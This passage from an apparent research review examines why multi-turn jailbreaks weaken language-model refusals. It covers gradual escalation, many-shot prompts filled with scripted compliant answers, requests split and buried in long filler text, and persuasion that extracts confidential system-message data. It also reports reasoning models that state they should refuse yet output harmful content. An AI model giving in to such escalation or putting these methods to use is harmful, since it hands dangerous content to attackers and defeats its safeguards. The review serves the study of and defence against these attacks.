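In single-turn tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten conditions that the training had not covered. One of the ten was a plain request with no attack, but leaving it out raises the 3.8% only to about 4.1%. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon showed that the method was weaker than it looked against attacks that alter the numbers the model receives in place of words. A few changes to the attack raised its success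 rate to 100%. Chat users can't alter those numbers, but they can send many messages over the course of a conversation.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. Two of the researchers had helped create Crescendo. An attacking model pursued each of ten harmful goals 20 times, with up to ten turns per conversation and up to ten chances to withdraw a message and try again. Another model judged the replies. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

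Escalation may not explain the whole gap between 54.2% and 3.8%, because the two studies used different goals and judges, and the escalation test allowed many retries. Only a controlled comparison of attack methods could isolate the effect of the extra turns. Comparing each model with its own baseline is fairer. Circuit breakers removed about 90% of the successes in the single-turn tests and about 16% in the escalation test. Their effect also varied widely between goals. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another. Some of this variation is noise, because there were so few runs per goal.

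### The same reply after different conversations

To find out why circuit breakers so often failed to stop these attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful escalations. They carried these out by hand against the model with circuit breakers, because the judging model did not always agree with their definition of success. The same conversations also succeeded against the original model.

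The researchers kept the final, harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. With $k = 1$, the model processed only the last user message and the reply. With $k = 2$, it also processed the previous turn, and so on up to the full conversation. For each $k$, they recorded the hidden state of every token in the reply. Since the reply never changed, any difference in these states had to come from the text before it.

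To tell whether a hidden state looked harmful, the researchers then trained a probe for each model, a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. The training data came from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker work. The probes' test accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the one with circuit breakers. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so parts of the same reply could be in both the training and test sets, which would somewhat inflate these figures.

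For both models, the probe tended to class a smaller share of the final reply's tokens as harmful as more turns were included. In an invented example, the probe might class 120 of a reply's 200 tokens as harmful when only the last turn precedes the reply, but 30 when the full conversation does. The share would fall from 60% to 15% for the same reply. In four of the five conversations, the biggest drop came between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. The share rose considerably when the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the goal.

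This counts against the idea behind circuit breakers, that the hidden states for a harmful output don't depend on how the user obtained it. Here the states depended heavily on the preceding conversation. The breaker had learned to respond to harmful text in single-turn settings, and after an escalation the same text no longer produced similar states.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that gradual escalation works because each message lacks explicit harmful content, so the model's states stay in a region associated with harmless text and it complies. Its answer becomes part of the context for the next message, in which the user again asks for only a little more. In their account, the context contains everything needed to produce the harmful answer by the last turn, but the states still resemble those for harmless text.

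The researchers ran two further tests to find which parts of the conversation were responsible. In one, they merged all the earlier messages and replies into a single user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and four of the five merged prompts still got a harmful answer from the model with circuit breakers. So the division into turns and the markers showing which parts the assistant had written hardly mattered. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker builds up the text gradually, but it seems to have the same effect if it arrives all at once. The merged version has little use as a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's replies.

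In the other test, the researchers masked the model's earlier replies so that the final reply could not draw on them directly. In some conversations the share of harmful tokens then rose, which suggests that the earlier replies had helped make the context look harmless. In others it barely changed, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for that effect. Five conversations are too few to settle how much a model's own answers contribute, and experiments on edited histories address that question more directly.

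### What the probes may have measured

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than harmfulness. They trained the probes only on single-turn examples, and an escalating conversation differs from those in many ways besides harmfulness.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect malicious requests from the hidden states of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data but often fell sharply on new collections of harmful requests. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a weapon to one about making bread. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers still labelled at least 75% of these harmless requests as malicious. Most of the errors disappeared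 when the researchers reworded the sentences, because the classifiers had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

Those classifiers used states from the end of a prompt, whereas Bullwinkel's used states from the reply. The fixed reply also rules out one simple version of the problem, since a probe sensitive only to the reply's wording would have given the same output every time. But the context could have changed the states in ways unrelated to harm. For example, the last message of an escalation often refers to earlier ones and makes little sense without them, so some of the drop between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ may come from restoring the messages it refers to. A useful control would put the same harmful reply after an equally long conversation on an unrelated subject, but the study didn't include one.

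The study also didn't show that the change in hidden states caused the model to comply. Arditi and colleagues had added and removed the refusal direction and watched refusals appear and disappear. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the states but did not push them back towards the harmful region to see whether the model would then refuse.

Other measurements of hidden states only partly agree. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that as researchers put more adversarial examples before the same harmful request, its hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B moved steadily towards the harmless side. In *TrajGuard* (2026), the hidden states of jailbreaks often looked harmless at the end of the prompt but drifted into the harmful region as the model wrote its reply. Bullwinkel's probes showed the reverse for the final reply, although the attacks, models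 and measurements were different. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes a less gradual shift, in which most of the movement from refusal to compliance happened in the first step of the attack.

The best-supported finding, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also emphasise, is that the hidden states for the same reply differ greatly between single-turn and escalated settings, and that a defence trained on one setting did not carry over well to the other. This finding does not depend on what the probes measure.

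### The foot-in-the-door comparison

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 experiments, people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, intrusive one, as *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) recounts. A separate, similarly titled paper, *Foot In The Door* (2024), applies self-perception theory, a standard psychological explanation of the effect, to language models. According to this theory, people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as cooperative and then act consistently with that image.

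Language models can behave in a way that looks similar. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. The models complied 47% of the time when asked directly and 83% when they had first answered an easier question about a related substance. These averages come from 18,000 conversations, all with reasoning switched on.

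Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why this works. They think the most plausible reason is that models learn from human writing in which people follow through on their commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative replies. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it. The direct request came with no earlier exchange, so the effect could come from commitment or just from having a closely related answer in the context.

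If self-perception were the explanation, it should matter who gave the earlier answer, since seeing a neighbour put up a small sign tells you nothing about your own willingness to help. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues merged the history into one user message, removing any indication that the model had written part of it, the results hardly changed. This better fits a simpler explanation, that the earlier text makes certain continuations more likely whoever wrote it. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from five conversations and one small model.

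The comparison also doesn't fully describe gradual escalation. People in the sign experiment knew that the second sign was much bigger, but the bookshop's customer never makes a big request. Each question stays under the threshold, which is enough to explain why the scorer lets them all through, without any change in willingness. The analogy fits better when the final request is explicit and unchanged, as in Meincke's experiment.

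The foot-in-the-door comparison is also a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Jordan's main experiment tested the opposite technique, called door-in-the-face, where a person first asks for far too much, is refused and then asks for less. This tends to increase compliance in people. On the same 60 requests, it raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% in Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan concludes that human influence techniques carry over "one model family at a time". Psychology can suggest which sequences of requests are worth testing, but the foot-in-the-door comparison mostly describes the pattern and doesn't explain what produces it.

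## How the model's earlier answers shape the next one

By the tenth turn of a conversation, the model's own replies make up much of its context. If those replies include answers it would normally refuse to give, the transcript shows an assistant that answers such questions. Because the model has learned to produce plausible continuations of text, it becomes more likely to answer the next such question too. Researchers have tested how much a record of compliance matters by writing the assistant's earlier replies themselves.

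### Learning from examples in the context

Language models can learn a task from examples in their context, without any change to their weights. If the context lists three English words with their Welsh translations and then a fourth English word, a capable model will usually give its Welsh translation. This is called in-context learning, and it normally makes models more useful.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed that a model can pick up compliance in the same way. They gave it an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers many harmful questions, followed by the question they wanted answered. Five examples did not work on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Around 128 examples were also enough to change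 how Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answered yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits.

The ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert made-up model replies, so the basic attack needed developer access. But if the model keeps giving in to the user over a long conversation, its real replies form a similar record.

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to a harmful reply, which can show a change well before any such reply appears. If $P_n$ is this probability after $n$ examples, the average of $-\ln P_n$ over many requests follows a power law:

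$$-\ln P_n \approx C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

When $K$ is zero, the formula plots as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. $C$ sets the line's height at one example, which the researchers call the intercept, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. In a toy case with $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives 10 for one example, corresponding to a probability of about 0.00005, and 1 for 100 examples, corresponding to a probability of about 0.37.

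The researchers found curves of the same shape on six tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from the examples, which is useful in ordinary tasks but made them more vulnerable to the attack.

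The attack could work without examples on the subject of the final question if the examples were varied. It failed on requests involving deception when every example concerned discrimination, but when the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception examples. Perhaps a narrow set shows only that the assistant answers questions on one subject, while a varied set shows that it answers anything.

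Who appears to have given the earlier answers also seems to matter little. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels in the dialogue, so that the "user" answered the "assistant". This changed the intercept but hardly affected the slope. If anything, it made the attack more effective, possibly because refusal training had not covered the unusual format. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw something similar when they merged a conversation into one user message. However, Anil and colleagues found that the hidden states for unfamiliar labels came to resemble those for the real ones as the examples accumulated, so the model may infer from the pattern which speaker is playing the assistant.

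Jordan points out that the earlier compliance in Meincke and colleagues' foot-in-the-door experiment was also scripted. It still raised the share of GPT-5 mini's replies that were not refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%.

### What fine-tuning did to the curve

How well a defence works depends heavily on which part of the power law it changes. In the toy case, an attacker needs 100 examples to bring the formula's value down to 1. Training that doubles $C$ to 20 raises that number to 400, while training that halves $\alpha$ to 0.25 raises it to 10,000. If $\alpha$ were zero, more examples would not help the attacker.

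Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. The trained models were less likely to give a harmful reply when the prompt contained few examples, but each further example still made a harmful reply more likely. More training of the same kind would therefore delay the attack but not prevent it, if the context had room for enough examples.

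They then trained models on many-shot attack prompts with up to ten examples, either rewarding harmless replies or demonstrating them. In tests with longer prompts, the intercept again rose and the slope on harmful examples again stayed about the same.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports, in contrast, that fine-tuning on many-shot attacks paired with suitable refusals also flattened the slope substantially. It reports that combining this training with a filter that removes imitation "user" and "assistant" labels from the input made the attack less effective while preserving the model's performance. The fixed slope found in 2024 therefore seems to reflect particular models and training data rather than a general limit on fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues had left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

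The researchers also tried to counter the examples by adding text to the prompt. Putting a few refusals of harmful questions before a 205-example attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the attack reduced the success rate to 2%.

### A Bayesian reading

One way to understand these results is to treat the transcript as evidence about which kind of assistant is replying. Suppose the bookshop's assistant is either discreet and usually refuses to reveal endings, or compliant and usually reveals them. Before the conversation starts, the probability that it is compliant is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99.

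Each time the assistant in the transcript gives away an ending, the odds change. If a compliant assistant is three times as likely as a discreet one to do this, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3. After $n$ such answers,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{99} \times 3^n, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

One answer raises the probability from 1% to 3%, and three raise it to 21%. Five raise it to 71%, because they multiply the odds by 243, to about 2.45. If the assistant then refuses once, and a discreet assistant is nine times as likely to refuse, the refusal divides the odds by nine, to about 0.27. This cancels two of the five answers and returns the probability to 21%.

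The ratio depends on what the assistant has answered. Both kinds would tell a customer when the shop closes, so that answer has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. This fits the finding that friendly conversation weakens refusals much less than steps towards the user's goal. A hint about the murderer's alibi might have a ratio of 1.5, and the evidence from many such hints would then add up over a gradual escalation.

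In this picture, refusal training could lower the prior probability of the compliant assistant without changing how much each answer shifts the odds. If training cut that prior a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the compliant assistant would still become the likelier one after nine revealed endings instead of five.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for this pattern in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the prior, the probability of each example and the efficiency of learning. The instruction-tuned version had lower priors for unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the inferred probability of those behaviours still rose close to its maximum in both versions.

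They also trained small transformers on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior over the sources, but not what the models had learned about each one. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations changed more of what they had learned. The effect of training appears to depend on the method and the amount, so these results are compatible with the flatter slopes reported in 2025.

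### Where the analogy breaks

A constant ratio per answer makes the evidence build up too quickly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona such as a narcissist. In their account,

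$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma n^{\beta}$$

where $b$ comes from the prior, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\beta$ is less than 1, so each new example adds less than the one before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

If $\gamma = \ln 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the bookshop example, the first revealed ending still triples the odds, but five endings now raise the probability to only about 11%, and it takes 18 to pass 50%. The change can still look sudden, because a steady rise in the log odds has little effect on the probability until it gets near 50%.

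Bigelow and colleagues also added persona directions to the hidden states, much as Arditi and colleagues had added the refusal direction. The model needed fewer examples to adopt a persona when steered towards it, and more when steered away. Their formula treats this as a change in the prior. If refusal works the same way, a framing that weakens the refusal signal and a record of earlier compliance would add to each other, so together they could lead the model to comply even if each was too weak to do so alone.

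Although their formula fits well, Arora and colleagues say they have not proven that language models are Bayesian learners. They compared the formula with three others, including the power law, on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* starts from a different theory, in which examples in the context act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. Both theories predict that more examples have more effect.

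The bookshop calculation also predicts that the order of the model's earlier answers in a real conversation makes no difference, and this prediction is easier to test. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the probability is 21% whether the refusal comes before or after the five revealed endings.

### Editing the history

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li and colleagues took conversations that had led to harmful answers, kept the final request the same and altered what came before it. Shuffling the earlier parts substantially reduced compliance, even though no text was removed. Cutting each part to 30% or 50% of its length also reduced compliance. Keeping only the last two parts led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, so more history did not always help the attack.

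They also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. Compliance fell in every case, most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening part. The position of a refusal could not matter in the bookshop calculation.

These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of natural conversations, because the researchers changed only the history. In their discussion, they give the direction of each effect but not its size, and they do not name the model. The reason for the effects is also uncertain, because a shuffled or shortened conversation makes less sense, and that alone could reduce compliance even if the history still implied the same things about the assistant.

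The inserted refusals included a warning that the information could be misused or cause serious harm. Anil and colleagues had found that a warning alone could stop most many-shot attacks, so the model may have been responding to the warning or continuing a pattern of refusing. Inserting a bare "No, I won't answer that" would help to separate these explanations.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the conversation history, so that Llama 3 8B received each message on its own. The attack success rate fell by 25.5 percentage points, more than when they removed any other component of the attack. They conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history, but most of them occurred without it. The complete attack had succeeded on 94.0% of goals with the same model and benchmark, so without the history it still succeeded on roughly two-thirds of all goals.

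Measurements of hidden states support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured the component along the refusal direction in the final layer of Llama 3 8B. It was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. They call this a monotonic decay and say that earlier compliant replies progressively reshape the model's states. The component does fall at every turn, but about 94% of the total drop comes in the first turn, when there is hardly any history. Elsewhere, the paper describes one decisive early jump followed by small movements.

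Those two descriptions are hard to combine into one account of gradual erosion. The attack's opening message also differed from the plain request in wording and framing, which probably explains much of the first drop in the refusal signal. The model's earlier answers may then have kept the signal low rather than caused that first drop.

### How long refusal and compliance persist

If earlier answers shape later ones, a model that has just refused or complied should tend to do the same again. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this in Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model a series of questions from two safety datasets and detected refusals by looking for typical phrases. On one dataset, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying. On the other, the figures were 89% and 70%. If the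 first pair of rates held indefinitely, the average run of refusals would last ten replies and the average run of compliance three.

In the study, refusal was more persistent than factual errors or agreement with the user's opinion. But the researchers had placed similar questions one after another, so the model may have kept refusing because of the questions themselves rather than its earlier refusals. For example, a bookshop's model that refuses to reveal the endings of novels will refuse three such requests in a row even if it cannot see the earlier turns.

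Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing replies to the same question after a refusal and after compliance. In the first test, which used the original conversations, a refusal was 57 to 59 percentage points more likely after another refusal than after compliance. With the question held fixed, the difference was about 17 points on one collection and 5 on the other. The second test used one model and a smaller set of questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the apparent persistence seems to have come from the questions rather than the model's earlier replies.

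The remaining effect is still consistent with the history tests. In the main experiment, each reply was most strongly related to the one immediately before it and less strongly to those two or three turns back. Persistence also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated topics.

One hypothesis is that a model can become "geometrically trapped" in one behaviour. The average hidden states for refusing and not refusing were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for giving wrong and right answers to factual questions. Across models and behaviours, behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more. But when topics changed from turn to turn, the persistence mostly disappeared even though the angles stayed about the same. A large angle therefore can't be enough to trap a model, though it may be necessary.

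The researchers left refusal out of their tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because filters in the companies' interfaces would have interfered. Some less direct evidence for closed models comes from work by Singhania and colleagues (2025), cited by Jordan, in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. This is only a correlation, and requests refused at once are likely also harder to get answered later.

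One of Jordan's experiments shows that a refusal doesn't always lead to another. Each request for a negative verdict on an institution came after a refused request on an unrelated topic. Five of the nine commercial models then complied less often, by 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points, but Claude Opus 5 complied more often, by 16.8 points, as did Claude Opus 4.5, by 10.7. In the Bayesian account, the refusal would have a ratio below 1 for some models and above 1 for others, which is hard to explain if a refusal is simply evidence of a cautious assistant.

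The content of the refusal may explain part of this. When the refused request was a more extreme version of the later one, all nine models complied more often than after an unrelated refusal. Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy that its refusal expressed. For example, a bookshop assistant who declines to name the worst novel because nobody could prove it can consistently name a personal least favourite. However, an assistant who declines to reveal how a novel ends would contradict that refusal by revealing the last chapter.

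Results from a second set of requests, taken from public safety tests, fit this reading. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. Jordan inferred the mechanism from behaviour alone, so the explanation remains a guess. It suggests that a refusal helps prevent later compliance mainly when the reason the model gave still applies to the new request.

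### Reasoning models that repeat an unsafe answer

Reasoning models have a chance, before they reply, to notice that a conversation has gone wrong. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether three small open models use that chance. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Over 15 turns, another model tried to persuade each one to supply dangerous technical information. The researchers ran 450 dialogues under five sets of instructions about whether anyone was monitoring the conversation, and three other models judged the reasoning and the reply separately in every turn.

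Sometimes a model's reasoning identified the problem and stated that it should refuse, but its reply still contained the harmful content. This happened in 9.8% to 13.8% of turns for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, depending on the instructions, and in at most 8.0% for the other two models. Both the reasoning and the reply were unsafe in 20.4% to 38.0% of Qwen's turns.

Kasu and colleagues also observed that a model could lock onto an unsafe reply and repeat it for the rest of the dialogue. We would expect this if the earlier reply had become a pattern in the context strong enough to outweigh the reasoning written just before the new reply. A model that copies its last answer needs little inference about what kind of assistant it is, so lock-in may result more from repetition than from anything like the inference described in the Bayesian account.

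The evidence for lock-in is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch between reasoning and reply. The main results are shares of turns, which do not measure how often a model locked in or for how long. All the dialogues used one scenario and one attacking model, and the judges were small open models that may have misread some of the reasoning. The researchers also did not replace the first unsafe reply with a refusal and rerun the remaining turns, which would show whether that reply caused the repetition. They leave open whether the mismatch is a weakness of small models or also occurs in the much larger models they were trained to imitate.

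## Whether length alone weakens refusal

A thirty-turn conversation differs from a single question in more than length. Suppose the bookshop puts its rule against naming the culprit in the system message. By the thirtieth turn, the model has far more text to read, the rule is thousands of tokens back, and the context probably contains clues, hints and earlier answers about the novel. If the model now names the culprit, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can separate them by adding filler (text unrelated to the request), varying the relevant text, or tracking how the model's replies change as the system message gets further away.

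### Distance from the system message

A model draws on earlier text through attention. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the current token with the tokens before it and give each of them a score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Because the total is fixed, new tokens can take weight away from old ones. This is called attention dilution.

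Suppose the bookshop's system message has 20 tokens with a score of 2 each, and every other token has a score of 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4 and $e^0$ is 1, the system message has a total weight of about 148 and each other token has a weight of 1. With 100 other tokens, the system message gets 148/248 of the attention, or 60%. With 1,000 it gets 13%, and with 10,000 it gets 1.5%.

Real scores depend on what the text contains, so dilution may be less severe than this. If the 10,000 other tokens were irrelevant and scored −3 instead of 0, the system message would keep 23% of the attention. Only measurements can show how much dilution happens in practice.

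In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight turns. Each copy had its own system message, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At every turn, the researchers asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed that copy's instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system message. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. After a further test in which the other copy had no instruction, the researchers concluded that the other copy's influence did not cause the model to stop following its own system message.

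They then measured attention in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system message dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply. If attention had been spread evenly over all the text, the share would have kept falling with every token, no matter who wrote it. Their explanation is that the model's own words produce hidden states much like those already in the context, while the other speaker's messages produce different ones.

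Kenneth Li and colleagues say this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. When they artificially increased the model's attention to the system message, the model followed the message's instructions more consistently, which suggests that attention plays some part. But those instructions were harmless ones about language, format or character, and the researchers did not test refusals. The result matters most for a rule that exists only in the system message, like the bookshop's. Refusals learned in training depend on the model's weights, which do not change during a conversation.

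### Harmful requests in long documents

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that length matters for refusal itself. The researchers gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each either whole or in two to four incomplete pieces that the model had to put together. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question. Some prompts contained nothing else, while others scattered the request or its pieces through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as safe.

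The table shows the percentage of safe replies for six of the models and for all 15 together. The figures for split requests are averages over three ways of dividing them.

| Model | Whole request, no filler | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Split request, no filler | Split request, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
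| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 97 | 33 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| All 15 models | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |

Filler made little difference to most models when the request was in one piece. Much of the five-point drop in the average comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which shows that length alone can badly weaken refusal in a particular model. The other 14 models still averaged about 97% at 64,000 tokens.

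Splitting the request lowered the average much more, from 100% to 55% before the researchers added any filler. Filler lowered it by another 13 points, 12 of them by 16,000 tokens. If the amount of text mattered, we would expect another clear drop between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, but the average fell by only one point. Perhaps pieces of a harmful request look suspicious when they are alone in the prompt, and any reasonably long book hides them.

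GPT-OSS 20B correctly put together 95–100% of harmless requests that the researchers had split and buried in the same way, so the models were not simply getting lost in the text. At 64,000 tokens, it handled all the harmless requests in the hardest format correctly, but only 40% of its replies to the harmful ones were safe. The position of the pieces in the text also made little difference. However, the scoring gives the same "safe" label to a model that tries to help and fails as to one that refuses, which could be why Qwen3-Next appears to get safer with more filler.

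More reasoning reduced the effect of length. With GPT-OSS 120B set to low reasoning effort, the share of safe replies to split requests fell from 72% without filler to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort it fell from 92% to 63%. In its reasoning at 16,000 tokens, the smaller GPT-OSS 20B put the pieces together but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. A long context seems to make this recognition harder, and more reasoning can partly offset this.

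These were single prompts, not conversations, so they provide little evidence about how refusal changes from turn to turn. Fu and colleagues also cite a follow-up to the many-shot experiments, which suggests that longer contexts make the attack more effective even when the repeated examples are harmless or meaningless. That would be an effect of length itself, but in a prompt that already contains an attack.

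### Escalation compared with equally long conversations

A successful escalation is nearly always longer than a plain request, so comparing the two can't show whether the extra length or the extra content weakened refusal. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on this question in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks. They contrasted an "accumulation" hypothesis, in which a longer history weakens refusal whatever it contains, with an "organization" hypothesis, in which the arrangement of the harmful intent across turns matters even at the same length.

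In one experiment, researchers asked for something harmful directly, repeated the request with small changes of wording after each refusal, or escalated to it from safe related topics. Repetition and escalation produced conversations of similar length. Repetition raised the attack success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct request. Escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points, from 12% to 71% for GPT-4o, 43% to 82% for DeepSeek-V3, 34% to 96% for Llama 3 and 5% to 44% for Llama 3.3 70B.

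This is good evidence that extra attempts and extra turns don't explain why escalation works. It is weaker evidence about length in general, because the repeated requests left refusals in the context. Earlier refusals often make a model more likely to refuse again, so they may have offset some of the effect of length. An equally long chat about a harmless topic, such as gardening, would have been a cleaner control.

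The other experiment used the same number of turns in every condition. Before the final harmful request, the researchers asked questions that became steadily more harmful, stayed at a low level of harm, or came in a random order. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Steadily rising | Low level throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
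| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

The rising order was always the best or tied for the best. On Llama 3 it beat both alternatives by more than 30 points, and on the two Vicuna models the random order ruined the attack. Length can't easily explain these differences, because it was the same throughout. But the low-level questions worked as well as the rising ones on both Vicuna models and nearly as well on Qwen2, so careful escalation isn't always necessary. Even the mildest of these questions had some harmful content, so they were not filler.

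Siyuan Li and colleagues conclude only that their results are consistent with organisation contributing something beyond the volume of context. They did not show that length has no effect. Most of the models in the second experiment are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

In 2026, researchers tested whether three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, would protect confidential data in their system messages, and used neutral conversations as a control. Adding up to 843,000 tokens of filler to a single prompt did not weaken this protection. Neither did 300 turns of neutral conversation, which totaled about 210,000 tokens, but 300 turns of persuasion eliminated it in only 44,000 tokens. The neutral conversation put almost five times as many tokens after the system message as the persuasion did, so distance from the system message did not explain the failure either.

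The persuasion also had to form a coherent story to work. When the researchers mixed persuasive and neutral messages at random, the protection held even when 75% of the messages were persuasive. However, they ran each filler condition only three times per model, and they tested whether models kept data confidential, not whether they refused to help with serious harm. Fu and colleagues' results are still consistent with theirs, since Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to whole harmful requests were 100% safe at every length.

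### A formula for when a chatbot tips

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, derived a formula meant to predict when a model's output will change from good to bad. A university press notice, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), described the tipping point as when the model's attention has been "stretched too thin", which sounds like dilution. Johnson and Huo's later work emphasizes content.

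In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), they simplify the model drastically. They treat the whole network as one attention head and represent each sentence by a single vector. The average hidden state of six sample phrases gives a vector $\mathbf{g}$ for good answers, and six other phrases give a vector $\mathbf{b}$ for bad ones. Both vectors stay fixed, and the model nearly always chooses the likelier output. If it begins with good answers, the number it gives before turning bad is approximately

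$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{b})\, e^{\mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}/T}}{(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{g})\, e^{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{g}/T}}$$

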